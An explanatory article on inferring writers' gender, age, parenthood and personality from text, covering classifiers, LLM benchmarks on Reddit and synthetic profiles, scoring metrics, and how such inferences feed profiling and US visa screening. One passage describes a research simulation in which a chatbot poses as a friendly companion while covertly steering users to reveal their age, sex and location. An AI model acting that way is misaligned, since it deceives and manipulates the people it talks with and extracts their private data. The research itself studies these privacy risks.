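# Inferring gender, age, parenthood and personality from text: the risk of profiling and what task-limited labels do about it

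## What it means to infer a speaker's attributes from text

Attribute inference means deriving a personal characteristic, such as gender, age group, parenthood or a personality trait, from a text, whether or not the text states it. Computational linguists have built software to do this since the early 2000s, usually calling it author profiling. Anyone can now get the same kind of guess from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that carries out tasks described in words.

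A Japanese version of the sentence "My grandchildren are playing" carries the labels "elderly" and "adult" in the WhoSaidIt dataset, which the language-learning company Duolingo released in May 2026. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) print it as a sample in their paper, *WhoSaidIt*.

### Two questions about one sentence

The speaker of a text is the person, real or fictional, to whom a reader attributes it, while the author is the real person who wrote it. Some of a speaker's attributes are easy to infer. Anyone who says "my grandchildren" and means it has grandchildren, even if the speaker is a cartoon character. A reader can't conclude the same about the author, because a childless course writer of twenty-six could have written the sentence.

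The two answers can also differ in ordinary people's writing. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which thousands of players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 of each user's tweets. One user, a 16-year-old boy, had typed hearts and a "loveyou", and 77% of 181 players guessed that he was female. He talked mostly with female friends and may have picked up their style. For 32 of the 200 users, most players guessed the wrong sex.

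Nothing in the boy's tweets states or implies a gender, so a strict reader would have left the box empty. The players filled it from their expectations about who types hearts, so their guesses don't answer the textual question. Strict readers leave the box empty most of the time because, as Gao and colleagues put it, "most textual inputs can be uttered by any speaker."

Personality research distinguishes automatic personality recognition, which tries to infer the traits people report in themselves, from automatic personality perception, which tries to infer the traits observers attribute to them (*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, 2025). Observers' impressions of a person can be wrong even when many observers share them.

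### Stated, implied and merely correlated cues

"My grandchildren are playing" states that the speaker has grandchildren. Researchers call such a passage a self-disclosure. *Beyond Social Media Analytics* (2020), a study of online support groups, gives "I'm a female" as a more direct example.

The sentence also implies that the speaker is an adult and, barring step-families and the like, has had a child. It is less certain that the speaker is elderly, since some people become grandparents in their forties. Duolingo's "elderly" label avoids this problem only because its definition covers anyone identified as a grandparent. Implication always depends on background knowledge, which may not hold everywhere. Gao and colleagues give the example of driving, which suggests adulthood in some countries but not in those where teenagers may legally drive.

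The English sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, since a grandmother and a grandfather would use the same four words, but a statistical model may still produce a guess. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, compared the vocabulary of 14,464 American Twitter users and found that most of the kinship words whose use differed by gender, including "grandma", "kids" and "child", were more common among women. Software trained on such data would probably shift its estimate for our sentence towards "female", and that shift would reflect who used family words on Twitter in 2011.

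A correlation between word choice and a writer's attributes can also come from a third factor, such as genre. Bamman and colleagues describe a study of blogs by Herring and Paolillo in which men and women at first seemed to favour different classes of words. But women wrote more diaries and men wrote more blogs that collected links, and the difference disappeared within each genre.

Current models still make mistakes when they infer age from cues that only correlate with it, such as formality. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six LLMs three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked the models to match them to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, hedging style, while the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's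 answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials. Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36, but when Lee removed the three options and asked for an estimate, it named an age near 17 in only about a quarter of trials. Lee chose the texts because they run against the stereotype, and three texts on one topic are not enough to establish how common the error is.

A cue must also be about the speaker. "Are your grandchildren playing?" suggests that the listener is a grandparent, and "Her grandchildren are playing" that someone else is. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish the gender of the speaker, the person addressed and the person discussed. In their example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the addressee is male and the speaker is female, while "Hello!" shows neither person's gender. *Beyond Social Media Analytics* warns that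 gender words in advice posts often describe the person receiving the advice rather than the writer.

### How software assigns a label

The oldest method is a hand-written rule, such as one that labels a text "elderly" if it contains "grandchildren". Ross (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, notes that such rules take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and miss most cases because they depend on a few keywords.

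Supervised learning replaces the rule with examples. Annotators mark a large set of sentences as "elderly" or "not elderly". The software turns each sentence into numbers, in the simplest design a 1 for every vocabulary word that occurs and a 0 for every word that does not. Training then finds a weight for each word, so that the weighted sums reproduce the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, the method that both Nguyen and colleagues and Bamman and colleagues used for gender, converts the sum *s* into a probability:

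*P*(elderly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the number for a word, each *w* its weight, and *b* a starting value. Suppose training has produced a starting value of −3, a weight of 4.2 for "grandchildren", −0.2 for "playing" and zero for "my" and "are". The sum for our sentence is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73, which is above one half, so the software assigns the label. If "neighbour's" also has a weight of zero, "My neighbour's grandchildren are playing" gets the same probability, although it is no evidence of the speaker's age. More complex models use word order and avoid some of these errors.

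Rare words can also mislead a classifier. If three men and no women in the training data happen to mention "John", an unrestrained model will weight the name as near-proof that an author is male. Bamman and colleagues countered this with regularisation, a penalty that keeps individual weights small. Their classifier used the 10,000 most common words and word-like items, and correctly predicted the gender of 88% of users it had not seen in training.

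The classifier adds up the weights of words that state an attribute, imply it or merely correlate with it, without distinguishing between them. The procedure works the same way wherever the labels come from, but their source determines what the classifier estimates. If annotators read each sentence and mark the attributes it shows, the classifier learns to predict what the text shows. Bamman and colleagues took their labels from users' first names, matched against US records, so their classifier estimates an attribute of the writers. A label that records a fact about the real writer is an author-level label.

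An LLM needs no further training for a new task. The user writes an instruction and adds the text, and the model generates a reply. Gao and colleagues print the prompts they used for the label "meat-eater". These give the model a role ("multilingual content reviewer") and define the task, and the detailed versions also list the conditions for a 1 and for a 0, with examples. The model must answer 1 if unsure and give a short reason followed by the score, which a program can then extract. The earliest of these prompts contained no worked example, but most of the later ones contained one. For our sentence, a user might ask whether the text shows that the speaker is elderly or a grandparent. By changing one line, the user could instead ask for the likely age and sex of whoever wrote it, which is a question about the author rather than the text.

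### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose an annotator and a classifier have each gone through the same 100 sentences looking for elderly speakers. The numbers are invented.

| | Annotator: elderly | Annotator: not elderly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: elderly | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Classifier: not elderly | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The classifier matches the annotator on 94 sentences, an accuracy of 94%, but a program that never assigned the label would reach 90%. Precision and recall measure performance only on the label of interest. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are right, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true cases that the classifier found, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. The program that never assigned the label would have a recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision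 + recall), which gives 0.73.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after allowing for luck, and researchers mostly use it to compare annotators, where neither judge counts as the truth. Luck can account for a great deal. Hladká and Holub (2021) work out that if two annotators label at random, one choosing the commoner of two categories 90% of the time and the other 80%, they will still agree on 74% of items. The formula is

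κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the table, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 for "elderly" plus 0.88 × 0.90 for "not elderly", or 0.804, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.804) / 0.196, about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the Twitter game, the players' majority matched the users' recorded sex in 84% of cases, ten points below the raw agreement in the table. But men and women were almost equally numerous, so chance agreement was only about 50%, and kappa was nearly the same, at 0.68.

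All these scores depend on the reference labels. An F1 of 0.9 against annotators' readings of a sentence is evidence that the software labels sentences much as they do. Testing whether it is right about the sentences' authors requires labels of the authors' actual attributes.

### From the PAN contests to language models

Early studies mostly used long English texts, and classified formal writing or blogs by the author's gender with roughly 80% accuracy. Methods became easier to compare in 2013, when PAN, a series of public contests in digital text forensics, added author profiling. *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) required entrants to predict each author's gender and age band (13–17, 23–27 or 33–47), and the organisers included chat lines by sexual predators posing as minors. The best of 21 entries predicted both correctly for 39% of authors writing in English, against a baseline of 16.5%,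 which is about the accuracy of guessing among the six combinations.

Rosso, Potthast and colleagues report in *Evolution of the PAN Lab on Digital Text Forensics* that the 2013 labels were self-reported, so when a system disagreed with a label, nobody could tell whether the system was wrong or the user had lied. For 2014, the organisers checked Twitter users' names and photographs for gender, and estimated age from the year a degree began on a person's LinkedIn profile. They added personality in 2015, with labels from a ten-item questionnaire that users filled in themselves. All these labels are author-level. The systems used whatever cues helped. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, mention a team that counted phrases such as "my wife" and "my husband" alongside features of style.

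Scores rose, though some of the highest came from tests on very few people. The best gender result for Dutch, 97%, came from a test set of 32 users, 31 of whom were classified correctly. Up to 2017, the winning teams mostly used support vector machines, an older technique that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Neural networks had not yet overtaken them.

All of this work needed labelled examples for each attribute and each kind of text. According to *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024), LLMs differ from the older methods because they can infer attributes from an instruction alone, and they do so at far lower cost than a human profiler. The main demonstration was an earlier study by Staab and colleagues, which tested LLMs on 520 real Reddit profiles and eight attributes, as described in *SPARC* (2026).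 The researchers kept the profiles private because the data were sensitive. Yukhymenko and colleagues built a public substitute containing 7,823 comments written by LLMs playing 300 invented people. Humans checked the labels and graded them from 1 to 5 by how hard the inference is.

### What people use it for

Duolingo wants to match practice sentences to the fictional characters who speak them in its app, so that a line about grandchildren goes to an old character and not to a child. Gao and colleagues also suggest searching large corpora for language that expresses a particular attribute. A teacher, for example, might want fifty sentences that only a parent would say. Both uses only require an answer to the textual question.

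Other uses are designed to infer the attributes of real people. PAN justified its contest by citing forensics, security and marketing. For example, an investigator wants to know what sort of person sent a harassing message, and a company wants to know who dislikes its product. Protecting minors is another such use. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Since August, it has moved accounts that it estimates belong to under-18s into a version with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The evidence listed in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* includes the general topics a user talks about, the times of day when the user is active and the age of the account. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can correct the error by giving better proof of age, either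 a live selfie or a government ID, to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days.

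## How models recover these attributes from a person's writing

Software recovers a writer's gender from ordinary posts more reliably than age, and age far more reliably than personality. There is less evidence on parenthood. Most of the figures come from posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people write under pseudonyms, often at length, and mention details of their lives in passing.

### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit users

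*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine LLMs on 520 Reddit profiles, and much of the later research builds on this test. The profiles contained 5,814 comments, posted between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people tend to mention personal details. The researchers put each user's comments into a single prompt and asked the models to infer eight attributes, including sex, age and relationship status. The models had to explain their reasoning and give their three best guesses for each attribute.

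GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. It scored 97.8% on sex, 91.5% on relationship status and 78.3% on age. Llama-2 7B, a small open model, scored 51% overall. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the same profiles by hand, and estimated that an LLM did the work 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. Models rarely refused. Google's PaLM-2 models refused most often, at 10.7% of prompts, but many of those prompts contained comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

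General knowledge sets these models apart from the older classifiers. In the paper's opening example, a writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. An older classifier would have needed labelled posts from Melbourne to make that inference.

Staab and colleagues had no record of who the 520 users were. They read the comments themselves, noted every attribute they could work out and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They then tested the models only on labels with a certainty of 3 or more, which covered the sex of 279 users, the age of 120 and the relationship status of 165. The 97.8% therefore means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about nearly all the users whose sex the reader could tell. Those users were a little over half of the sample, and the other 241 were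 not scored on sex. Human readers and GPT-4 may also share wrong expectations. If both had assumed that the Dutch boy who typed hearts was a girl, the test would have counted GPT-4's answer as correct.

### Easy and hard inferences

The labellers also graded each attribute from 1 to 5 by how hard it was to infer. At level 1, the comments typically contain the attribute directly, while level 3 takes more reasoning. Level 4 takes less reasoning than level 3 but more knowledge, such as where people drink a certain local drink. The labellers could use a search engine for levels 4 and 5.

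The researchers ran all the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft to see how much the inferences depend on direct statements. The tool replaced names, places, dates, ages, numbers and words for kinds of people, such as "husband", with asterisks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy before and after anonymisation for the five attributes the tool covers: age, location, occupation, place of birth and income.

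| Hardness | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost half at level 1 and by 14 points at level 3. The level 5 figures rest on at most 20 labels, so they are weak evidence. After anonymisation, GPT-4 did better at level 3 than at level 1, presumably because the tool had deleted the statements that made level 1 easy but left the phrasing and context on which harder inferences depend. Writers have trouble seeing such cues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what an LLM could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance.

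Outsiders can't check the labels on the private Reddit profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues built a public substitute, SynthPAI, in which the correct answers come from the profiles of invented people. GPT-4 wrote these profiles, which cover the same eight attributes and describe each person's writing style. It then wrote comments as these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to hint at their attributes without stating them outright. A human reader corrected GPT-4's proposed labels for the comments and rated how hard each was to infer. When several of a person's comments pointed to the same attribute, the profile used the easiest comment's rating for that attribute.

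The reader's labels matched the invented profiles 83% of the time, which suggests that someone who reads all of a person's comments carefully, and labels only what seems inferable, will still get about one label in six wrong. The researchers then discarded the labels that didn't match. The human reader was therefore right about all 1,110 remaining labels, so SynthPAI can't be used to measure how often a model is wrong about texts that mislead people.

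GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, the best result among 18 models but about ten points below its score on the real profiles. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy and the number of labels in each dataset at each level for the relevant attributes. The Reddit counts include some labels that the researchers later dropped as too uncertain.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | GPT-4 accuracy |
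|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, Reddit | 48 | 185 | 66 | 12 | 0 | 97.8% |
| Sex, SynthPAI | 66 | 33 | 35 | 7 | 0 | 92.8% |
| Age, Reddit | 45 | 48 | 46 | 6 | 4 | 78.3% |
| Age, SynthPAI | 0 | 27 | 114 | 7 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Relationship status, Reddit | 37 | 113 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 91.5% |
| Relationship status, SynthPAI | 50 | 39 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 79.2% |

Real people often state their age. In the Reddit data, 30% of the age labels are at hardness level 1, while SynthPAI has none at level 1 and 77% at level 3. This difference probably explains much of the drop in accuracy on age. As on the real profiles, accuracy on SynthPAI generally fell as hardness rose, though large models did comparatively well at level 4, which depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

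Forty participants could barely tell the comments GPT-4 wrote from real ones (they were right 51.9% of the time), but the cues in those comments reflect how GPT-4 portrays the writing of a retired teacher or a young barista. A model that has learned similar associations will profile these fictional people more easily than real people with the same attributes.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested ten small open models on 525 synthetic examples that Staab's group had published. Newer families such as Qwen3 generally beat the Llama-2 models of 2023. Larger models did better within some families, but Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Gemma-4-12B also judged the free-text answers, including its own, which may have inflated its score. The researchers ran all ten models on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse a prompt.

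### Gender

Some writers state their gender. An invented shopkeeper in SynthPAI complains of "suppliers always doubting cuz im mujer", using the Spanish for "woman". When writers don't say, software relies on style and subject matter. *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) summarizes the findings of earlier studies of social media. On average, women used more pronouns, emotion words, interjections, emoticons and abbreviations such as "lol", while men used more standard dictionary words, numbers, links, technology words and proper names, especially those of sports teams.

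Each of these cues is weak on its own, and accuracy seems to grow with the amount of text. Jurgens and colleagues trained a classifier on people's own tweets, with at least 100 per person, and it identified gender correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers passed 90% on Reddit in the experiments of the 2025 doctoral thesis *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*. Its main dataset, PANDORA, holds 17 million comments by just over 10,000 users, an average of roughly 1,700 each. The platforms and methods also differ, so the amount of text is only part of the explanation.

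Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on data from PAN's 2018 contest, in which entrants had to predict the gender of Twitter users, and it beat all earlier systems by a wide margin. This result is better evidence about real writers than the 97.8% figure, because the contest's author-level labels don't depend on a reader's impression of the same text.

The models can't easily decline to answer in these tests. Makhlouf and colleagues counted any reply other than "male" or "female" as "non-binary", so a model that answered "impossible to tell" would have been recorded as asserting a third gender. Their own worked example shows how pressure to answer leads to guesses based on weak evidence. In it, an invented writer complains about traffic and prices in Qatar after paying 28 for "karak and snacks" (karak is a spiced tea). The researchers infer that the writer is probably a man because men there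 more often buy food at the roadside, though a woman could have written the same text.

According to the thesis, users' personality traits had a statistically significant effect on the errors of its gender classifier. A man whose personality leads him to write in ways more typical of women is presumably more likely to be mislabeled.

### Age

The writer in the Qatar example also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after coming home from school, which is a far better clue to age than the tea. Someone who was between 10 and 15 at the time is between 26 and 31 in 2026. The paper's answer, 28 to 33, is two years too high. Dated memories and mentions of school, retirement or grandchildren indicate a writer's stage of life, but they can also mislead. The shopkeeper in SynthPAI writes of customers "treating you like their grandma", which suggests an older woman but doesn't show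 that she has grandchildren.

Writing style indicates age mainly among younger people. In the studies that Jurgens and colleagues reviewed, younger people stretched words, played with capital letters, talked about themselves more and used more slang and acronyms. Style differs less from one age to the next among older people, so it does little to distinguish a 45-year-old writer from a 60-year-old.

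Scores for age are hard to compare because researchers measure accuracy differently. Makhlouf and colleagues accepted any guess within five years of the truth. Yukhymenko and colleagues also scored age against a threshold, so their 69.4% isn't the share of people whose exact age GPT-4 guessed. Other studies report a correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly with true ages and 0 when they are unrelated. The Reddit thesis reached 0.7, enough to account for about half of the variation in age between users. The classifier that Jurgens's group trained on people's own tweets reached 0.27. Their Twitter users were mostly young, with an average age of 21.3 and a standard deviation of under six years, and a high correlation is harder to achieve when ages vary so little.

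A system that can ask questions can actively seek clues about a person. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly companion while steering the conversation towards the user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot got age right 49.6% of the time and sex 67.9%, the latter not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Real people have no such instructions and might reveal more, or less if the questions made them suspicious.

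### Sex and age in transcribed speech

Results on podcast transcripts are more modest. *SPARC* uses two podcast collections with over 12,500 speakers. Given about 200 words by one speaker and 20 utterances by another, a system must predict whether the two have the same sex, or belong to the same age group. It scores each pair, and a threshold turns the scores into yes or no. At one threshold, the system accepts the same share of mismatched pairs as it rejects of matching pairs. This share is called the equal error rate, and guessing gives 0.5.

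GPT-5-mini had the best rate for sex on texts from different episodes, at 0.377. Its rate rose to 0.437 when both texts came from the same episode, so part of its success may come from what the speakers were talking about. For age, the best rate across episodes was 0.447, which the researchers treat as near chance. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than chance on age when they combined the two conditions.

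It would be a mistake to set 0.377 beside GPT-4's 97.8% on Reddit and conclude that speech gives away much less than writing. Judging a pair is harder than judging a person. Suppose a system names each speaker's sex correctly three times in four, and its errors on the two speakers are independent. It judges the pair correctly when it is right about both or wrong about both:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

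Its error rate on pairs is then 0.375, almost the same as the best result in *SPARC*. The passages are also ordinary talk, whereas the Reddit test scored only attributes that a reader had already inferred.

The labels also differ, because software assigned the speakers' sex and age from the sound of their voices and nobody asked the speakers. When three people listened to a sample of 50 recordings for each attribute, the majority agreed with the software on sex in 98% of cases but on age in only 64%. If a third of the age labels are wrong, even an excellent reader of transcripts would get a mediocre score, so the result for age is weak evidence that the words contain no information about it.

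### Parenthood

Neither the Reddit profiles nor SynthPAI has a label for parenthood. The nearest of their eight attributes is relationship status, a poor substitute because married people get the same label whether or not they have children. RedDust, a much larger Reddit dataset that *SPARC* lists among its predecessors, records family status based on users' self-disclosures.

Parenthood can also be a clue to other attributes. Jurgens and colleagues searched Twitter profiles for phrases such as "father to two girls" to label users as male. "Mom" was among the words that most distinguished tweets sent to women from tweets sent to men, and "stepfather" was typical of tweets sent to teenagers. These patterns don't show that vocabulary identifies parents, because a tweet to a woman that contains "mom" may be about her own mother, and a tweet to a teenager that contains "stepfather" may be about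 the teenager's own stepfather.

Without an accuracy figure for parenthood, we can only reason about where errors would fall. Parents have little reason to be indirect, and a sentence like "my son starts school today" would be at level 1 of the hardness scale. An LLM that labels people as parents only from such statements should rarely be wrong. How many parents it finds depends on how many mention their children, which will vary between a forum on parenting and one on motorcycles.

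Inferring that someone has no children is much less reliable than inferring that they do, because people seldom say they have none. One SynthPAI comment comes close, praising single life because you end up "saving money for travel over childcare", and a reader might reasonably infer that this person is childless. Someone who never mentions children may just be talking about other things. A model that must answer yes or no for every user will have to guess about these people, probably from their age and relationship status.

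### Personality

No document records how anxious or outgoing a person is, so researchers predicting personality from text must first decide which measurements of it to treat as correct. *On Text-based Personality Computing* (Fang, Giachanou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies and found two systems in common use. Forty-five studies used the Big Five, which scores people on continuous scales for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Fourteen used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types by placing them on one side or the other of four divisions, such as extraversion against introversion.

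Personality scores come from questionnaires, which have 15 to 240 questions for the Big Five. Some researchers give the questionnaire to volunteers and collect their writing. Others search social media for people who have posted a result or put a type such as "INFP" in their profile. This yields far more data but doesn't show which test each person took or how seriously they took it. PANDORA's labels were collected this way.

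Psychologists object to the Myers-Briggs types mainly because two people just either side of the midpoint get opposite labels although they are nearly alike, and because the types came from a theory that has gained little empirical support. The Big Five has much stronger research behind it, but its scores still contain error because people misread questions or answer carelessly, and some questions measure the wrong thing. None of the 60 studies dealt with this error. Of the 41 that used an existing, publicly available questionnaire, nine didn't name it, and only four reported evidence of its quality.

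Measurement error limits how accurate any method can appear. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If the reliability is *R*, even perfect predictions of the trait would correlate with the scores at only √*R*, or about 0.89 when *R* is 0.8.

Actual predictions fall far below that. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, predictions of the Big Five traits from Reddit comments correlated with users' scores at 0.2 to 0.4, and extraversion was the easiest to predict. Correcting 0.4 for a reliability of 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between people, and 0.2 accounts for 4%. Predictions this weak may reveal a tendency across thousands of users, but they are of very little use for judging any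 one of them.

Results for Myers-Briggs types look better. The same thesis reports F1 scores of 75% to 82% on the four divisions, and an accuracy of 42% on the full type against a baseline of 25%. The task is easier because the software only has to choose between two options on each division. A good score shows that it can reproduce the types users post, but not whether those types describe their personalities. Even a choice between two options can fail on Twitter, where Jurgens and colleagues tried to tell extraverts from introverts by their own tweets and got 65.3% right, compared with 64.8% for always answering "introvert".

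A personality classifier may also measure something other than personality. Young people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a model can misclassify as impulsiveness or a lack of conscientiousness. Women on average use more emotional vocabulary, which a model can misclassify as neuroticism. Since gender and age are much easier to recover, a classifier may predict personality largely by detecting them. Fang and colleagues suggest checking that a prediction doesn't change when someone swaps a singular noun for a plural, and that predicted traits correlate with one another in the ways psychologists expect.

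The thesis proposes a method that starts from statements in validated questionnaires, such as "I often feel blue", and searches a user's comments for passages with a similar meaning. It then adds up the matches for each trait, so a reader can trace every score back to something the person wrote. If it finds too few matches for a trait, it gives no score. Its predictions were competitive with those of the usual methods.

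In the thesis, LLMs assisted by writing additional statements to search for and by rating people's traits from small sets of matching passages, alongside human raters. These experiments suggest that LLMs can do some of the reading a psychologist would otherwise do. The experiments don't establish how closely an LLM's judgment of a stranger's personality from their posts would match their questionnaire results, and neither of the Reddit-style benchmarks covers personality.

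### What other people's messages reveal

Even people who watch what they write can't control what others write to them. Jurgens and colleagues predicted Twitter users' attributes using only the tweets addressed to them, with at least 100 such tweets per user. These incoming tweets predicted gender correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the users' own tweets. Religion and diet were also easier to predict from incoming tweets. Predictions of extraversion barely beat the baseline, at 67.3%.

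The cue is often a form of address, such as "bro" in one tweet and "you ladies" in another. Topics and word choice also differed: men received more tweets about teams, players and coaches, and women received more with words like "beautiful" and "lovely". Most of the improvement in predictions came from the first few correspondents, and adding more than about 20 helped little. Friends with closer ties to a user gave better evidence of gender and age, but not of religion, diet or extraversion, which friends may not know about.

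Age is the exception to the general result. Predicting it from incoming tweets gave an average squared error of 28.8, compared with 17.2 from users' own tweets and 38.1 from always guessing the mean. But the correlations were almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.27, and correlations that low can't reduce the error so much within a single group of people. The researchers tested each method on users with enough tweets of the relevant kind, so the groups probably differed in age, which makes the comparison weak evidence.

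More recent language models can also infer a person's gender from the messages they receive. In *Recipient Profiling*, Bórquez, Keller and colleagues (2024) trained three such models on telephone conversations, film dialogue and the questions that journalists ask tennis players. All three predicted the recipient's gender better than chance in each setting. But models trained in one setting and tested in another mostly scored between 51% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had evidently learned habits specific to each setting. Journalists, for instance, ask male players more about the game itself, and screenwriters decide how their characters address women. These cues reflect how people treat men and women, so a model would probably mislabel a woman whom others address as they usually address men.

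Someone who wants to hide from this kind of inference could try to attract different correspondents. Jurgens and colleagues simulated this by redirecting to each user some tweets that strangers had sent to other people. If the user knew which features the classifier relied on, a 25% increase in correspondents reduced its accuracy on gender to near chance. Users who didn't know this, and took on people who had been writing to the opposite sex, needed an increase of about 80%. The simulation assumes that the new correspondents wouldn't change how they write, so people who had been writing to a man would write to a woman in the same way.

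## How an inferred attribute becomes profiling or surveillance

A guess about a writer's age or family has no effect on the writer until someone uses it. Profiling means automatically processing data about real people to evaluate them or predict something about them. It is one tool of surveillance, the systematic watching of people. A text usually comes to affect its writer in four steps: someone collects the text, infers an attribute from it, attaches the attribute to an account or a named person, and makes a decision about that person.

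### From a forum post to a decision

Suppose someone writes "my son starts school today" on a forum. Duolingo would only label the sentence "parent". A data broker, a company that trades in personal information, could attach the same label to the username, creating a record about the person that it could add to whenever they post. If the username can be linked to an email address or a real name, a shop could buy the record to market school uniforms to that person, and an employer could look them up when they apply for a job.

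Lists like this can contain many errors, especially when the attribute is rare. Suppose software looks for expectant parents among 100,000 forum users, of whom 2,000 are expecting a child. It finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The list then holds 1,800 expectant parents and 2,940 other people, so only 38% of its entries are right, even though the software classified 97% of the users correctly. A shop can tolerate these errors because showing an advert to the wrong person costs it very little. If an employer used the list to decide whom to interview, any of the 2,940 could miss out on a job because the software wrongly inferred a pregnancy.

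### Visa screening in the United States

The best-documented recent case concerns political views rather than gender or parenthood. According to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025), which cites senior State Department officials, a programme called "Catch and Revoke" included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The reviewers were looking for sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. One official said that a post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. Some posts state such a view outright, but a reader would have to infer it from others, such as a call to stop the bombing of Gaza, and might well be wrong.

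Three large labour unions sued to stop the programme in October 2025 (The Intercept, 2025). Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (UAW, CWA and AFT, 2026) alleges that analysts at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) search noncitizens' posts for views the government dislikes and send some of their reports to the State Department. Officials there may search further before considering whether to revoke the noncitizen's visa or find that their presence could harm American foreign policy. Either decision allows DHS to arrest the person and begin deportation.

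The government doesn't admit any of this, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), argues mainly that the unions have no standing, meaning they haven't shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. It also disputes their reading of a State Department instruction from March 2025. The instruction allows consular officers to revoke a current visa only on "particularized information" that makes the holder ineligible under specific provisions of immigration law, and a suspicion isn't enough.

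Records from a different trial support part of the unions' account. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigated that case against the government, lists internal documents that the court released in January 2026. DHS completed a report on Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian student, on 6 March 2025 and referred him to the State Department the next day. On 8 March, an official there wrote a memo on his removal from the country. The court released similar files on four other students. According to the institute, the DHS reports focus on the students' speech and associations, and repeat unverified allegations from groups such as Canary Mission. That suggests that outside groups had already singled out at least some of these students. The institute's account mentions no software that inferred anything about them, so these five cases are evidence that speech can lead to deportation proceedings,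 but not that automated inference was involved.

Software's role in the wider programme is harder to establish. The agencies didn't answer questions about the contracts behind it, according to Documented's *How AI Is Reshaping U.S. Immigration Enforcement* (2025). Amnesty International says that the programme combines social media monitoring with automated threat assessments, and that tools from the companies Babel Street and Palantir play a key role.

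DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI systems, describes one such tool in more modest terms. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses the software to detect and translate text, recognise images, and help analysts find further accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that belong to a person. These functions mostly help to connect posts with people, and an officer reviews the possible matches. DHS states that the output is never the sole basis for a decision, but it rates the tool "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that this category covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. CBP put the tool into operation on 1 January 2025, but the inventory for that year still lists its impact assessment and pre-deployment testing as in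 progress.

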